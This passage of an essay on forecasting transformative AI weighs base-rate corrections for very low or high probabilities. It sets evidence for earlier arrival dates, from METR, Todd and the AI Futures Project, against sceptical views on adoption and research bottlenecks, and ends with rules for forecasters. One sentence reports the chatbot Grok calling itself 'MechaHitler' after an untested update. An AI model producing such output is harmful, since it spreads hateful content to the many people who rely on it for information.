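Few people now dismiss transformative AI outright. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century has not dismissed it. But most of LEAP's panel would call its arrival before 2028 very unlikely, so the rule applies mainly to claims about the next few years.

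### Raising a 2% forecast

Forecasters whose own estimate is very low need another correction, based on how often things happened that earlier forecasters had dismissed with similar confidence. Dismissed developments happened about 5% of the time. Most of the people who dismissed them gave no probability, but if they typically meant 2%, a new 2% forecast of the same kind should be raised to 5%.

Other probabilities need adjusting too, or a forecaster who says 3% would end up below one who says 2%. A common approach is to raise the odds to a power:

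new odds = (old odds)^k

If k is 0.76, odds of 1 to 49 (2%) become odds of 1 to 19 (5%). The ratio for the invented panel is also 0.76, but that is a coincidence.

| Stated probability | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0.5% | 5% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 95% |

Correcting for the record raises the early probability in a forecast but leaves the median unchanged. Someone who gives transformative AI a 2% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2055 would move to 5% by 2030 and keep 2055 as the median. The early risk is then two and a half times as large, which matters to anyone planning against a danger. The correction is uncertain, because the evidence behind the 5% is compatible with anything from 1% to 12%.

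*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* reached an estimate of 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, such as inventing the algorithms, making them cheap to run, scaling up chip production and avoiding a war. The formula raises that to 1.5%. Most of the ten probabilities were above 50%, so the low estimate came mainly from multiplying them. If each step's chance of failure were a fifth smaller, the product would be 2.1%, about five times as large. A forecaster would have to be very accurate about all ten steps to defend a figure as low as 0.4%.

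The record is also a reason to lower high probabilities, and by more than the formula does, because Kahn and Wiener and RAND's experts all expected far more than arrived. Based on the 1960s lists, someone who is confident that a technology will arrive by a given date therefore has reason to expect it later, and only someone who has nearly ruled it out has reason to expect it sooner.

The size of the correction depends on where the 5% comes from. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, at least a quarter of the dismissals proved wrong within about a year. That overstates the usual rate, because one product accounts for several of the errors. But a 2% forecast about what AI will do on a computer next year probably needs a bigger correction than a 2% forecast about antigravity.

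### The case for earlier dates

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a member of LEAP's panel. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054, some 28 years too late.

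The errors extended beyond tests. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies were earning $100 billion by July. Todd found that company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, and only slightly. When they said "six months", six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate. Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the result favors his view, but he also counts his own misses.

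He traces his errors to two habits. When AI began improving faster in 2024, he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. He also treated equal percentage-point gains on tests as equally hard, though on a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that some 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project take this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching that factor by November was below 4%. If METR is right, the boldest forecasters had given little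 chance to something that was about to happen. However, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and this one report changed the group's forecast dates more than anything else did.

Trend extrapolation, which has a fairly good record, also favours early dates. The AI Futures Project described a simple version in August 2026. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put this at 2, and he estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He guessed that a company would prefer AI to all its human engineers when uplift reached about 20. Then

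months needed = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

or about May 2028. Each of the inputs is shaky. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but an earlier METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.04 and keeping everything else the same puts the date in 2030. Even so, a starting value near the bottom of the evidence delays the result by only about two years.

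More complicated models are not obviously more reliable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Project's model uses 33. Changing just one of those 33, which describes whether the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, can move the forecast arrival of the automated engineer from 2028 to 2049.

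In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asks how much evidence people should demand for transformative AI. He thinks those who call the idea too wild usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look very unlikely. For example, most startups that expect to be the next Google are wrong. Each comparison gives a starting probability, and he asks how low the plausible ones are for AI.

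One comparison is with other centuries. If humanity has thousands of centuries, few can be the most important one. Karnofsky replied that technology has advanced so fast and so recently that this one is plainly unusual, which brought the starting chance up to about one in a thousand, still a hundred times below his own estimate. Another uses only the length of the attempt. If people have tried something for n years without success, the chance that they succeed in the next m years is

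m ÷ (n + m + b)

where b is 1 for someone who began with no idea how hard the task was, and larger for someone who expected it to be hard. AI research began in 1956, so n is now 70. With b = 1, the chance over the next ten years is 12%. With b = 299, which means giving the first year a chance of one in 300, it is 2.6%. An Open Philanthropy report used more elaborate versions that also counted researchers and computing power. In 2021 it put AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

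Those estimates are modest and use almost no information about AI. Karnofsky concluded that well-researched forecasts don't have a huge burden of proof to overcome. He also warned against rules that reject whatever sounds wild, because people who did live in the most important century would use them to conclude that they didn't. The warning is fair, but a rule that rejected every development would also have been right about roughly nineteen in twenty of the dismissed ones, though it could not have identified the exceptions.

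### The case for later dates

The old lists of forecasts contain far more false alarms than missed revolutions, and AI's founders were among the most overconfident forecasters of their time. Karnofsky replies that this overconfidence was mostly limited to the founders' generation. His reply somewhat weakens the objection that "they always say this", but it doesn't change the general finding that people who know how a technology might work tend to expect it too soon.

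The leading sceptical view today is more about how fast AI is adopted than how fast it is invented. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over decades. A slide presentation by Narayanan separates the invention of a method, its conversion into products, early adoption, and the adaptation of firms and laws around it. Better models speed up the first stage, but a hospital still has to buy the product, train its staff and work out who is liable when it fails, and higher test scores don't speed up those steps.

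Todd's figures partly support this. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But the revenue forecasts he collected were too low, so customers adopted AI faster than even forecasters who follow it closely had expected. The $100 billion a year is about a third of one percent of the American economy, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

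AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the essay's evidence of slow adoption comes only from the most cautious adopters. Its counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects may be gradual, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Both objections have merit. A technology can spread slowly through hospitals and quickly through offices, and AI, unlike electricity, could help to design better versions of itself.

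By late 2026 the two Princeton researchers had made their view more precise. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that the framework is right "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. He added that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect "the speed of human and organizational change" to hold society back more than the technology does. On that reading, they could accept the AI Futures Project's date for superhuman researchers and still expect the economic transformation decades later.

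In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings, and that any process with several steps is limited by the step that speeds up least.

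His point about bottlenecks is easy to put in numbers. If AI speeds up a share a of research by a factor u and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ u)

Suppose coding takes up half the time in AI research and AI makes coding 20 times faster. Research as a whole then goes only 1.9 times faster, and even infinitely fast coding would only double its speed. For research to go ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, including choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

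METR's estimate bears directly on this because it concerns overall progress, which Thorstad would expect to be hard to speed up. A doubling makes it harder to argue that bottlenecks are already limiting progress, but it doesn't refute him, since it comes from one company over a short period when spending was also rising. Experts also disagree about what would happen without those bottlenecks. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports that some doubt that automating AI research would transform the economy at all. Thorstad's objections therefore count most against forecasts in which AI goes from superhuman researcher to master of every profession within a year. They have little bearing on a median of 2050, which doesn't require an explosion of any kind.

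### Which reference class, and has anyone already corrected?

Both cases take their base rates from real records, but they disagree because they put AI in different reference classes. Grouped with inventions that sounded strange in 1967, most of which failed, AI looks likely to fail too. Grouped with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, it looks certain to matter but slow to do so. Judged by the record of official solar power projections, it looks like a steep trend that cautious people keep expecting to flatten.

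A forecast of transformative AI makes several claims at once, so no single reference class fits it. For what AI will be able to do on a computer, the best class is probably AI's own recent record, where forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. For work in the physical world, it is the record of robots and driverless cars, which most forecasters expected too early. For effects on the whole economy, it is the spread of earlier general-purpose technologies. Someone who applies AI's own record to all three claims will expect the transformation too soon, while relying only on the spread of earlier technologies would have meant missing what happened in mathematics in 2026.

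Experts may also have made this correction already. In 2021 Karnofsky felt he had to defend giving transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. LEAP's median expert now gives AGI about 53% by 2060 and 80% by 2100. The definitions differ, but the forecast he expected readers to find wild is now roughly the middle of expert opinion. A reader who moves today's forecasts earlier in the belief that experts dismiss AI would be correcting for an attitude that most of them have given up.

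If forecasters were still lagging, their revisions should keep moving in the same direction, as those to the official solar projections did. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* compiled the dates that well-known forecasters have published. They generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. These reversals look more like people reacting to news than holding on to an old assumption. The most recent moves have been large, though. The Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033 earlier in 2026 and came forward by more than two years within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated engineer from late 2029 to mid-2028.

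LEAP's panel has changed its views less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average on Silver's scale rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Both groups expected AI to handle software tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, but it reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The panel answered before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and before METR's report. Its next dates will probably be earlier, so 2050 is probably out of date.

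Forecasters who gave early dates have mostly been moving them later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed their scenario described, and later data raised this estimate to between 70 and 90%. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated engineer by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The formula above would have lowered these only to about 65% and 84%. Because he had already corrected by more than the record suggests, a reader who discounted his forecast again for overconfidence would be correcting twice.

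Eli Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to know whether such an adjustment helps. In 2025 his group's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had. By November he and his colleagues expected an AI that could replace whole research teams in 2027. If they are right, even the model's date was too late.

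### Rules for a forecaster

1. Write down the event, the judge and the conditions before choosing a date. The same LEAP experts put two milestones twenty years apart, and the date of 2050 assumes arrival this century.

2. Give separate dates for what AI can do and for what it changes. Since 2024 forecasters have been too slow on mathematics and programming, while driverless cars and effects on jobs have lagged behind many predictions.

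3. Begin with the trend, then list what could bend it. Trend lines beat expert opinion in the reports of 1964 to 2000, but the growth of electricity demand broke after 1973. For AI, the candidates include a deliberate slowdown, a shortage of chips or money, and research steps that AI can't speed up.

4. Treat an expert's dismissal as mild evidence against a claim, and count it once. In the invented panel it lowered 6.5% to 5%. On the Hudson Institute's lists it was stronger, but it never counted in a claim's favour.

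5. Be slow to go below 2% for anything that competent people are seriously arguing about, at least over ten years or more. About one dismissed development in twenty happened. Anyone who wants to use 0.4% should have a long list of earlier forecasts at that level that held up.

6. Cut high probabilities as well. Fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely came true by 2000, so "95% by 2035" needs as much defending as "1% by 2035".

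7. Vary the input that got the least attention. Cotra spent the least time on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that was the number that moved her date by most of a decade.

8. Keep old forecasts and look at the direction of the changes. If the last four revisions all moved the date earlier, the fifth can be made now. If they went back and forth, there is nothing to correct.

9. Use AI forecasters for ordinary questions that will resolve soon. Alexander notes that nobody yet knows how quickly their skill fades on other kinds, such as what would happen if some condition were met. Nobody can have checked their thirty-year forecasts either.
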